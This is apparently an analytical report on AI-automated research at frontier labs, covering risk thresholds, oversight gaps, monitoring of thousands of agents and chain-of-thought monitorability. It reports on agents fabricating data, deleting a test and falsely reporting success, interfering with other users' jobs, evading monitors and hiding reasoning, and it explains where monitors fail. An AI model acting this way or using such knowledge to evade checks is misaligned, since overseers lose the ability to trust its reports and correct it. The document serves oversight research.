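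In May, METR concluded that this evidence didn't support the claim. METR found that the survey had a small sample and poor framing, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". It also objected that the argument left out how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because its own tests had shown that the model couldn't do the research in important fields, and because there were no public reports of the model automating such a field. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. In its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which accounted for planned corrections, METR still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

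METR's objection about partial automation matters most for early warning. Everyone at a company may answer "no" when surveyed on whether a model can replace a researcher, even if people and models together are already working much faster there. Anthropic's own threshold was based on the pace of progress, so evidence that its models fell short of full automation could not rule out that the company had reached that threshold.

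Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, listed the new threshold among the changes to its policy. By then, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the models had saturated the company's best task-based tests, and Anthropic was less sure of its "low" rating for the risk from automated research. The company therefore had to rely more on evidence about its own speed, which is harder to measure.

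The public version put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2, but according to Brinsa, the private version described a higher figure as plausible.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The July threshold compares the current pace with an earlier one, so the two measures can differ. METR's October estimates, for example, imply that AI was multiplying the pace by about 1.7 while overall progress had doubled. Anthropic could then truthfully say that AI had not doubled its speed, even though AI was plausibly the main cause of the doubling. Readers could easily take that statement to mean that the company was below its threshold.

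The August report covered models up to 15 July. When it was published, nobody outside the company had publicly checked its claims about research speed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review but hadn't. He thought it should request one next time. METR instead reviewed the section on automated research as part of its longer assessment of the company.

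On 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible, because a warning should come before the danger. The delay is more troubling, because almost four months had passed since 15 July. At twice the earlier pace, that is more than seven months' worth of progress.

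By then, Anthropic had changed its public position, stating in an early November filing for a sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, reports that the company expected future models to reach it soon but maintained that current ones had not. Investors therefore read that the threshold was close within days of METR's readers learning that Anthropic might have passed it in the summer.

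Cotra went further and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She argued that METR's judgment that progress had roughly doubled satisfies the first part of the threshold, and that its judgment that AI had become the main reason for the faster pace satisfies the second. The second step is strong because the threshold requires only that AI be a plausible cause.

The first step is weaker. METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's progress between March 2024 and October 2025, whereas the threshold refers to the fastest rate the company had sustained before AI contributed much. If that rate was higher than the average for METR's period, the factor would be lower. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised by a true factor of 1.3. But under the rule, a doubling counts whether the company has observed it or only expects it, and the filing shows that Anthropic expected to meet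 the threshold soon. Cotra's reading is therefore reasonable and may well be right, but the public evidence isn't enough to confirm it. Anthropic could settle much of the disagreement by publishing the earlier rate it uses for comparison.

A lower threshold would have depended less on such details. Mowshowitz notes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 already put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in late September. If Anthropic had also set a first alarm at 1.5, it would have had to respond then, without working out whether the true figure was slightly above or below 2.

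## Human review when models do most of the research

Warnings are useful only if people at the laboratory can still act on them. They have to understand what their agents are doing and be able to change it. Chan and colleagues define oversight as this combination of understanding and informed control. A laboratory can lose either part even if its staff keep all their formal powers.

### The oversight gap

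The oversight gap is the amount of oversight that research needs, which Chan and colleagues call "oversight demand", minus the amount that the laboratory achieves. Neither quantity has a unit, and companies would disagree about how much delay or expense a given amount of oversight is worth. The definition is still useful for working out whether a change widens or narrows the gap.

Demand for human review grows with the amount of work to check, the rate of errors and the damage an error could do. Automation increases the amount of work, because agents produce code, experiments and decisions faster than people. It also increases the potential damage if it speeds up progress, since each decision to train a new model could then lead to a larger jump in ability. The error rate could rise or fall. Better models may make fewer mistakes than people, but they can also game their tasks, and attackers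 can plant harmful examples in their training data.

How well a laboratory oversees its research depends on its expert staff, time and monitoring tools, and on how much it uses them. Excellent reviewers achieve little if the laboratory skips reviews to save money. Automation can add capacity for oversight because it frees researchers from routine work, agents leave detailed records, and the laboratory can watch agents continuously, which employees would not accept. But researchers may use the saved time to make models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight again. The laboratory may also decide that it needs fewer researchers, and those who stay may come to understand its systems less well.

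Losing touch with the details is not always harmful. Chan and colleagues point out that programmers once wrote instructions close to the machine's own language. Higher-level languages hide those instructions, yet they let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as intended. The comparison is only partly reassuring. Compilers rarely have bugs and translate the same program the same way every time, but an agent given the same request twice may write two different programs, so experience with one is a weaker reason to trust the other.

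### Eight times the output with the same review hours

At Anthropic, the eightfold rise in merged code has made human review a bottleneck. If review hours don't grow with output, reviewers have less time for each change. Suppose a team makes 100 code changes a week, five of which contain a serious error. Its reviewers have 50 hours, or 30 minutes per change, and at that pace they catch 80% of the errors, so one gets through each week.

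Agents then raise the output to 800 changes a week, with the same error rate. The team now has 40 errors to find in the same 50 hours. The table assumes that a quick look catches 30% of errors and a two-minute glance catches 15%, and that the team can identify 50 risky changes that contain half of the errors.

| How reviewers use the 50 hours | Time per change | Changes a person sees | Errors caught | Errors missed |
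|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents: careful review of all 100 | 30 minutes | 100% | 4 | 1 |
| Careful review of a random 100 | 30 minutes, and none for the other 700 | 12.5% | 4 | 36 |
| A quick look at all 800 | 3.75 minutes | 100% | 12 | 28 |
| Careful review of the riskiest 50, a glance at the rest | 30 minutes for 50, 2 minutes for 750 | 100% | 19 | 21 |

In the last two rows, the company could truthfully report that a person looks at every change, even though more than 20 times as many errors get through as before. Better models would help, but with random sampling the error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.14% to bring the missed errors back down to one. Automated review would also help. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents. If a tool removed that share of the errors before human review, random sampling would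 still miss 24.

A laboratory can also move people from writing code to reviewing it. One engineer in a staff study by Anthropic (2025) estimated that the job had become at least 70% reviewing and revising. If the team in the example raises its review time from 10% to 70%, it can check 700 of the 800 changes as carefully as before. But it can't repeat that increase. If output doubled to 1,600 changes, even reviewing full time would cover only 1,000 of them.

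People see an even smaller share of the records agents leave as they work. IT之家 reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these go to a person.

### Delegation and loss of skill at Anthropic

Reviewers need skill as well as time, and Anthropic's study of its own staff is the most detailed account of how using AI might affect that skill. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts from its coding agent. The respondents used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it. They mostly handed over tasks that were boring, self-contained, unimportant or easy to check, and kept design decisions and anything that depended on taste or on knowing the organization.

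People were therefore delegating roughly what they could supervise, but the amount they delegated was already growing. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took in a session without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. Human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, and the share of sessions devoted to design or planning rose from 1% to 10%. A year later, Claude led 26% of the work measured by Anthropic's automation index, though the index and the survey aren't directly comparable. People may also have sent fewer messages because Claude needed less correction, not because they had become careless.

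Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it. One employee explained that an engineer who tracks down a fault by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code and documentation, but learns how the system works in the process. When Claude goes straight to the fault, the engineer learns less. This knowledge matters most when a bad suggestion looks good. A security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way", and thought a talented beginner might have proposed the same thing.

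Other employees weren't worried. Some said they were learning faster, and one said they had lost skills they no longer needed. A few did some tasks without AI to stay in practice. The interviews show that people at the company took the problem seriously, but nobody measured whether their skills had declined. The answers weren't anonymous, and the interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, who may have had stronger opinions than their colleagues. A yearly exercise in which staff looked for planted errors without AI would provide much better evidence.

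More recent evidence suggests that human expertise is still valuable, but that some people are losing track of their work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more someone knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. However, in comments Anthropic published in June 2026, one employee said they hadn't written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything broke and said, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

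The work that benefits most from AI can also be the hardest to supervise. According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Anthropic found the largest productivity gains on complex tasks, where Claude also struggles most. Automating the tasks where AI saves the most time may therefore increase a laboratory's need for expert reviewers fastest.

### Whether people still control the decisions they make

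People at a laboratory usually keep the right to choose research directions, approve experiments, review code, judge results and veto deployment. Each of these roles can become a formality even if the same person still holds it.

| Role | When it becomes a formality | Evidence of real control |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing directions | People pick from a list that models wrote and ranked | They sometimes choose something that wasn't on the list |
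| Approving experiments | They approve a short plan, and the agent makes every later choice | They set limits on the agent and can stop the run |
| Reviewing code | They skim whatever has passed the automatic tests | They find faults that the tests missed |
| Judging results | They read only the agent's own report | They open the data and repeat part of the analysis |
| Vetoing deployment | They can't question the evidence, or refusing would cost too much | They have delayed or rejected a model |

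People probably have the most control today over the choice of research directions. Even there, an agent that gathers the evidence and writes the options can settle much of the decision before a person sees it. The survey of high-stakes decisions that Chan and colleagues propose would detect this influence.

Approving an agent's experiment covers less than it seems to, because the agent makes many of the important choices afterward. A reviewer might approve a test of a new data filter without knowing that the agent will discard three failed runs and report only the fourth. The reviewer would need to see all four runs or forbid the agent to discard any.

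Human code review can catch problems that tests miss. METR's *june august 2025 progress report* (2025) states that an agent's code for a small set of real software tasks often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review. Models have improved a great deal since then, and many people at Anthropic now consider Claude's code about as good as their colleagues'. But as errors become rarer, careless review becomes harder to notice. If 1% of changes contain an error, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 99% of the time.

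Judging results from an agent's own report is especially risky. Chen, Wang and Qu's survey of 1,250 papers on self-improving AI describes ResearchArena, a test in which agents carried out whole research projects. When automated reviewers saw only the finished papers, they scored the best agent's work as highly as the average human submission to a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers who could also examine the underlying materials found these scores too generous. In another test, researchers gave seven leading models tasks that the models could not complete honestly because data was missing. All seven made up data, and only some disclosed it.

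Deployment decisions are rare enough that people can take their time over each one. But whoever holds the veto usually sees a summary of tests, and an error in judging those tests will carry through to the decision. Chan and colleagues also warn that automation could leave such decisions to a handful of people with few checks on them. Those people could then control the models with very little oversight from the rest of the company or from society.

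How a laboratory organizes these roles may matter more than how many people fill them. Chen, Wang and Qu cite an economics experiment in which the reliability of joint work depended less on the model's ability than on how people and AI divided the task. Whether people committed themselves in advance, who was accountable, and the order in which they made decisions all mattered. A laboratory could apply this with little effort by having researchers write down what result they expect, and what would change their minds, before they read an agent's analysis.

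### Signals that can replace human judgment

When people can't check everything, a laboratory needs some other way to decide whether a change is an improvement. Chen, Wang and Qu rank four kinds of signal, starting with the most reliable:

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks every step of a proof | The proof may be about the wrong statement |
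| Execution feedback | Running code against a set of tests | Code can pass the tests and still be wrong |
| Learned judge | A model that grades another model's answers | The judge has limited competence, and models can learn to exploit it |
| The model's own assessment | How confident the model is in its answer | Models can be most confident about their mistakes |

The less reliable signals apply to more kinds of work. For example, a proof checker can't assess an essay, but a model can produce a confidence estimate for any output. Researchers have mostly built self-improving systems where reliable signals exist. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counts 45 self-improving systems. Of these, 31 used targets that a machine could check, such as a test suite or an answer key, and the other 14 used open targets, such as a reward from their environment. This pattern partly reflects what researchers find easy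 to measure and publish.

AI judges are the obvious substitute for human reviewers, and laboratories already use them widely. In one well-known comparison, they agreed with people about 80% of the time, but they tend to give higher scores to longer answers and to their own writing. If developers train a model hard enough to raise its score from such a judge, the quality of its work rises at first and then falls while the score keeps rising. The problem is worse when the judge and the model share weights, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

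AI can take over a surprising amount of judgment when it has reliable outside signals. The survey describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the entire post-training of a 30-billion-weight model for several weeks without human help. It changed the data and methods, started training runs and decided what to keep. It came eighth out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, with a score of 0.86 compared with 0.87 for the best human entry. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was rising while its outside score was not, and it began to count suspiciously high internal scores against a candidate. People are supposed to notice this kind of problem. The system still needed the outside score to find it, and people had chosen the goal.

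Choosing the goal is harder to hand over to models. Part of the work is judging whether a proposed direction is sound, and researchers can test how well models do this. On a benchmark called SoundnessBench, 12 frontier models assessed 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already rated, and the models were consistently too optimistic. But in an experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems predicted which of two ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Models may well learn to make such judgments.

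The other part is deciding which questions are worth asking and when to abandon one. None of the four signals measures this, because each applies to a question that has already been chosen. Suppose a laboratory's agents keep improving its model's score on short programming problems. The tests are fair, the agents are honest and every gain is real, but customers now need help with projects that last for weeks. The agents could not learn from these results that they should stop. Chen, Wang and Qu call this failure "frame lock-in", and think that noticing it requires a point of view outside the loop's criteria.

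This is a strong argument that current signals can't replace people in setting research directions, but it doesn't show that people set them well. Researchers also spend years on measurable questions that turn out not to matter. The human advantage may come mostly from contact with customers, colleagues and critics who don't judge research by the laboratory's scores, and people could lose that advantage if they spent their days reading agents' summaries.

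### The co-improvement proposal

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, written at Meta, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that laboratories should build AI specifically to do research with people, so that people and AI make each other more capable. They call this co-improvement, and think laboratories are wrong to aim instead for AI that improves itself without people.

Weston and Foerster answer the objection that laboratories already work this way by comparing research collaboration with programming. Models became good at writing code because companies created benchmarks and training data for it, whereas they have learned to collaborate on research mostly as a by-product. Weston and Foerster want laboratories to measure and train collaboration skills directly. These would include helping people identify problems, design experiments, analyse failures and settle disagreements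 within a group of researchers.

Weston and Foerster expect research by people and AI together to be faster than pursuing full autonomy. Major advances in AI have often combined new data with new methods, as when the image-recognition network AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures. People found these combinations only after many dead ends. Since people and AI currently have different strengths, a joint team should find the next such advance sooner. Weston and Foerster also expect joint research to be safer, because people who take part at every step can redirect it, while an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal.

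The claim about speed is plausible for now, but Weston and Foerster offer no experiment to support it. Chan and colleagues suggest giving the same research tasks to people, to AI and to mixed teams, which would help test the claim. Even if mixed teams did best today, the result might not last, because Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects. Once people only slowed the work down, speed would be a reason to leave them out, and the case for co-improvement would rest on safety and the value of human participation.

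Competition gives laboratories a reason to drop human review. Suppose an experiment takes agents eight days and human approval takes two. A laboratory that drops the approval can run experiments 1.25 times as fast. If better agents then finish in one day, dropping the same two-day approval makes the laboratory three times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the temptation to remove human steps grows as the other steps get faster. A company that kept the human steps could fall behind a less careful competitor, and Anthropic uses similar reasoning to explain why a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish little. Weston and Foerster urge the whole field to adopt their goal, but they don't explain what would keep a company to it when a rival had stopped waiting for human approval.

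Researchers can attend every meeting and approve every run but still lack control over the research if they can't tell a good proposal from a bad one. Co-improvement is meant to prevent this by making people more capable too, which would make a laboratory better at oversight. Anthropic's study of its staff suggests that this won't happen automatically, since some employees learned faster with Claude while others stopped learning how their systems worked. Weston and Foerster propose benchmarks for the AI's part in the collaboration but no comparable test for the people. A laboratory pursuing co-improvement could check every year whether its researchers had become better at finding faults in an agent's work without AI help.

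## Monitoring thousands of research agents as one process

People can read only a tiny part of what a laboratory's agents do, so other AI models check most of it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Most monitoring covers one agent at a time. That works for faults confined to one agent's session, but a research system can also go wrong while every agent in it seems to behave well.

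### How a laboratory monitors its agents

An agent that removes duplicate pages from training data might work for several hours. Software logs its instructions, the commands it runs, their results and usually the model's written reasoning about what to do next. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common to have a language model review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both, alongside ordinary security software.

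A real-time monitor checks an action before it takes effect. If the agent tried to delete the original pages along with the copies, the monitor could block the command, end the session or alert a person. An after-the-fact monitor reads the whole session once it has finished. It can't prevent the deletion, but it has more evidence and might detect that the agent ignored the same warning ten times. Staff can then restore the data and restrict what the agent may do.

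AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds two further stages, auditing a model before deployment and investigating incidents afterwards. Investigators need stored logs, sometimes in enormous quantities. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet. That search would have been impossible if Anthropic had kept only the sessions its monitors flagged.

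Asking a person to approve every step is a poor substitute for monitoring the agents as one process. Claude Code used to ask for approval this way, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the requests, perhaps without reading many of them.

Anthropic has expanded its monitoring in stages. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending after-the-fact checks to most of the remaining internal use of its frontier agents. The company also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks while it built a monitor for them. Some stayed closed until people could review them by hand. Monitoring is harder during training, because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor flags it may learn to evade the monitor and keep the bad behaviour. Anthropic modified the new monitor to avoid creating that incentive.

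### What one block in 47,000 means

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at the same time. 杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month. Real-time monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of these decisions.

If there were exactly a billion decisions, spread evenly over 31 days, the agents made about 32 million a day and the monitors blocked about 690. If all 30,000 agents ran around the clock, each made about 1,075 decisions a day and had one blocked roughly every six weeks. A person spending five minutes on each block would need about 57 hours to review one day's blocks.

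As 杨 points out, the block rate is neither an error rate nor a rate of dangerous behaviour. Monitors stop some harmless actions and miss some harmful ones. The number of harmful actions that agents attempted is

$$H = \frac{B \times p}{d}$$

where *B* is the number of blocks, *p* is the share of blocks that stopped something harmful, and *d* is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches. The values of *p* and *d* below are invented.

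| Blocks per day | Share that were justified | Share of harmful actions caught | Harmful actions attempted | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 690 | 5% | 90% | 38 | 4 |
| 690 | 5% | 30% | 115 | 80 |
| 690 | 50% | 90% | 383 | 38 |

All three laboratories would publish the same block rate. A company can estimate *p* by having people check a sample of blocks, and *d* by staging sabotage as Chan and colleagues propose. The second estimate is less reliable, since real misbehaviour may be harder to spot than the staged kind. AISI tested its cheating monitor against examples people identified by hand, and still treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

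Changes in the rate are also ambiguous. If it halved next year, the agents might be behaving better, the monitor might be more permissive, or the agents might have become harder to catch.

A monitoring system's block rate should be reported alongside the share of all agent activity the monitors cover, because a monitor that isn't running blocks nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. These were contractors' chats, not research agents' sessions, but a count of blocked exchanges on those platforms would have shown no problem for eleven months. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring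 Systems*, tried to estimate the share of activity covered during three weeks inside OpenAI, and found several new weaknesses in the system as it stood in July.

### Harmless steps and shared mistakes

Even an accurate monitor with complete coverage would miss some problems. If a laboratory let any agent use up to 100 chips without approval, 300 agents working on related questions could each take 90 and together run experiments on 27,000 chips without anyone's approval. A monitor that compared each request with the limit would not block any of these requests.

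The same thing can happen to a safety test. One agent drops the ten slowest questions because they keep timing out. Another, seeing that scores now vary less, cuts the number of repeat runs. A third writes a summary stating that the new model passed. Each decision is easy to defend, but if the slowest questions were also the hardest, the model may have passed a test it would otherwise have failed.

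Another difficulty is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Three independent reviewers who each miss 10% of faults will all miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time, but three copies with identical blind spots will still miss 10%, and adding more copies won't lower that rate.

In an experiment reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services. A group could finish all eight available jobs only if at least six agents asked service A and at least two asked service B. If all nine chose A, they would finish only six. The researchers gave the agents random numbers to help them spread out. In two of the models, groups did markedly better when each agent got a different number than when all nine got the same one. Yet the rate at which agents chose each service was about the same in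 both cases, so a monitor studying them individually would have found almost no difference.

### Responsibility that no agent takes

Dividing a job among agents can also leave nobody checking the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model, on tasks where safety conflicted with business goals. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

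No program could meet both the 95% target and the cost limit. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them, which alone costs an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how far to favour safety over cost. In one arrangement, a single agent wrote the whole program. In the basic team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers who couldn't message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues tried five Claude models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times.

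Teams usually built less safe programs than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. More capable models had larger gaps on this task, but not on a second one, which was to build a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A laboratory therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on different work.

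Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find out what the teams did differently. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it endangered patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem if they did. They kept to their own modules, which social scientists would call diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders leave an emergency to somebody else. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 points more sepsis cases than teams. The difference fell to about 4 points after controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fits the news task less well, since these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

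Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Group chats helped some models on the sepsis task but not on the news task. Reviews by other agents did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close it either. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of what the whole system must do to be safe with a single safety lead, an agent that could change any file. The second most reliable was a safety lead without the document. On ten consulting tasks with Claude Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command also brought results back to the single agent's standard.

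The study counts the single agent's choice as correct. This is debatable, because a program that treated everybody would score perfectly on safety but be useless for controlling costs. The study also covers only Claude models and small teams. But for a laboratory, the exact gaps are less useful than the finding that giving one agent both the duty and the authority to fix a problem worked better than giving every agent the duty.

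### Agents that share chips and deadlines

Agents in a laboratory often work for different people who want the same chips. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings of this kind. It compared a single coordinator serving all users with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The figures here are for Claude Opus 5.

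| Setting | Coordinator | Team | Remedy and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share an overnight budget for running models | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value; teams of four and eight then beat the coordinator |
| Programmers share test machines before a release deadline | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | A lead, a common priority order and an early decision on what to drop: 97% |
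| Patients share a full clinic calendar | 84% of urgent cases handled successfully | 71% | Stricter booking instructions for every agent: 95% |
| Friends share a food order or a booking | Honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the team | | No checkout until the agent has read its messages: 73% of failed runs recovered, against 46% on a plain rerun |

In the first setting, which most resembles a research laboratory, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running OpenAI's and Qwen's models also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while agents running Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more value than comparable runs without it, so a laboratory that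 tracked only total output would have reason to welcome it.

Better communication did not always help. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's clinic team missed an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the necessary facts by the end. Opus 5's agents did better in the clinic when they couldn't message each other and relied on the shared calendar and patient notes.

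A lead worked well for computing budgets but made almost no difference to group orders, where the problem was that agents checked out before reading their messages. Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy for each setting by studying how its teams failed, and a laboratory would have to do the same for its own agents.

### How a flaw reaches the next model

An agent's unintended mistake can persist after the session that produced it. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent failed to convert a test, deleted it and reported that the tests had been converted. If 100 sessions contributed to a new model, and each had an independent 2% chance of such a misrepresentation, the chance of at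 least one would be 87%.

A deleted test causes harm later, when other agents' changes pass without it. Anyone who reads the favorable report has no reason to look for a missing test. If the laboratory also uses those tests to grade solutions in reinforcement learning, the successor model will earn rewards for solutions that the deleted test would have rejected, and it may then write tests for the model after it.

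Training data can spread a fault more widely than code can. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites cases in which even harmless or unrelated data had this effect. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that data that had passed a safety screen still made a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that flawed examples with little effect alone can have a stronger effect after researchers add clean examples.

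The last result is a problem for laboratories that check their training data one item at a time, because an example's effect depends on the rest of the data. Researchers made these flaws deliberately, so the experiments don't show how often similar ones arise by accident. Finding the cause of a flaw after training is also a research problem. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examines whether the mathematical traces of training can link a model's harmful answers to the examples that produced them.

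### Reasoning that monitors can no longer read

Monitors rely heavily on a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) because it can reveal why an agent took a step that looks harmless. This evidence is getting weaker. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on tests of models before release, Taylor and colleagues write that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected.

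One of those tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The results don't measure how often models do this in ordinary work.

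Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that the ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining. If so, each stronger base model will probably have more of this ability, whether or not laboratories want it. AISI's tests also suggest that recent models can get past some monitors more often than earlier ones. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

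Developers' choice of training methods can make agents' reasoning harder to monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several possible causes, including badly specified rewards and graders that accidentally see reasoning they are not supposed to judge. A laboratory whose agents help design the training could therefore make the next generation harder to monitor without anyone deciding to.

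*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a chain of five conditions for this kind of monitoring to work, with an indicator for each. When several indicators show trouble at once, the monitoring first failed at the earliest of those conditions in the chain. If companies published these indicators for every new model, outsiders could at least judge how much to trust a report that monitors had found nothing suspicious in the model's reasoning.

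### Monitoring the process

Process-level monitoring would follow a change from the agent that proposed it to the models it affects. For every accepted change, the laboratory would record which model version wrote it and on whose instructions, which data and tests it used, who or what approved it, and which later work depends on it. The agents should not be able to edit these records.

Suppose a company learns in October that a model it has used since August sometimes deletes tests. The company accepted 40,000 changes in that time, and its records might show that this model wrote 6,000 of them and that 300 of those altered a test. People could read all 300, then find out which training runs had used the altered tests. Without the records, they would have to search all 40,000 or hope that the problem was rare. Even with the records, skilled reviewers would still have to judge the 300 changes.

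The same records would provide figures that no single session contains, such as the combined number of chips that related experiments are using, the number of safety questions removed in a month, or the share of changes that only copies of their author have reviewed. Somebody must also be responsible for acting on those figures. The experiments on agent teams suggest appointing a safety lead with real authority, but nobody has tested whether what worked for eight programmers would work for 30,000 agents.

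Independent evaluators could check whether the monitoring does what the company claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside the company to test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and that they can be trusted. A company would struggle to establish the last claim alone, since its monitors often run on its own models and may share the agents' blind spots. Evaluators could bring a monitor built on another developer's model and compare what the two monitors catch.

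Audits also need to cover more than one generation. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development, so an audit just before release may come too late. A laboratory could train two small models, one with agent-written data and one without, and compare their behaviour before committing to a full run, though some problems might appear only at full size.

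Slow drift is easier to miss than a sudden fault. For example, each model might report its failed experiments honestly in one percentage point fewer cases than the model before it. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor, and tolerated a drop of two points, would never raise an alarm, even though the rate of honest reporting would fall ten points over ten generations. If the company instead compared each new model with the same early one, on tests that no agent had been able to change, it would detect the drift by the third generation.

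## Rules and pauses that act on the laboratory

Most rules for advanced AI take effect when a company releases a model or trains one with more than a fixed amount of compute. A laboratory can speed up its own research a great deal without doing either.

In early December 2026, Anthropic published results for three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the best model the company sells. A rule that takes effect at release would not yet apply to the November model, even if it were already helping to build its successor. Models can also do damage outside the company before release. *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company found out only after its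 models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

Compute thresholds have a different weakness, which is that a laboratory can make progress without crossing them. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote, in a post that 机器之心 quotes, that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and often far fewer. Some of those models advanced the frontier. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will need a ninth of that in two years, so laboratories will be able to train increasingly capable models below a fixed threshold. Better harnesses and faster testing can also speed up a laboratory while adding almost nothing to its training compute.

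### What California and the European Union require

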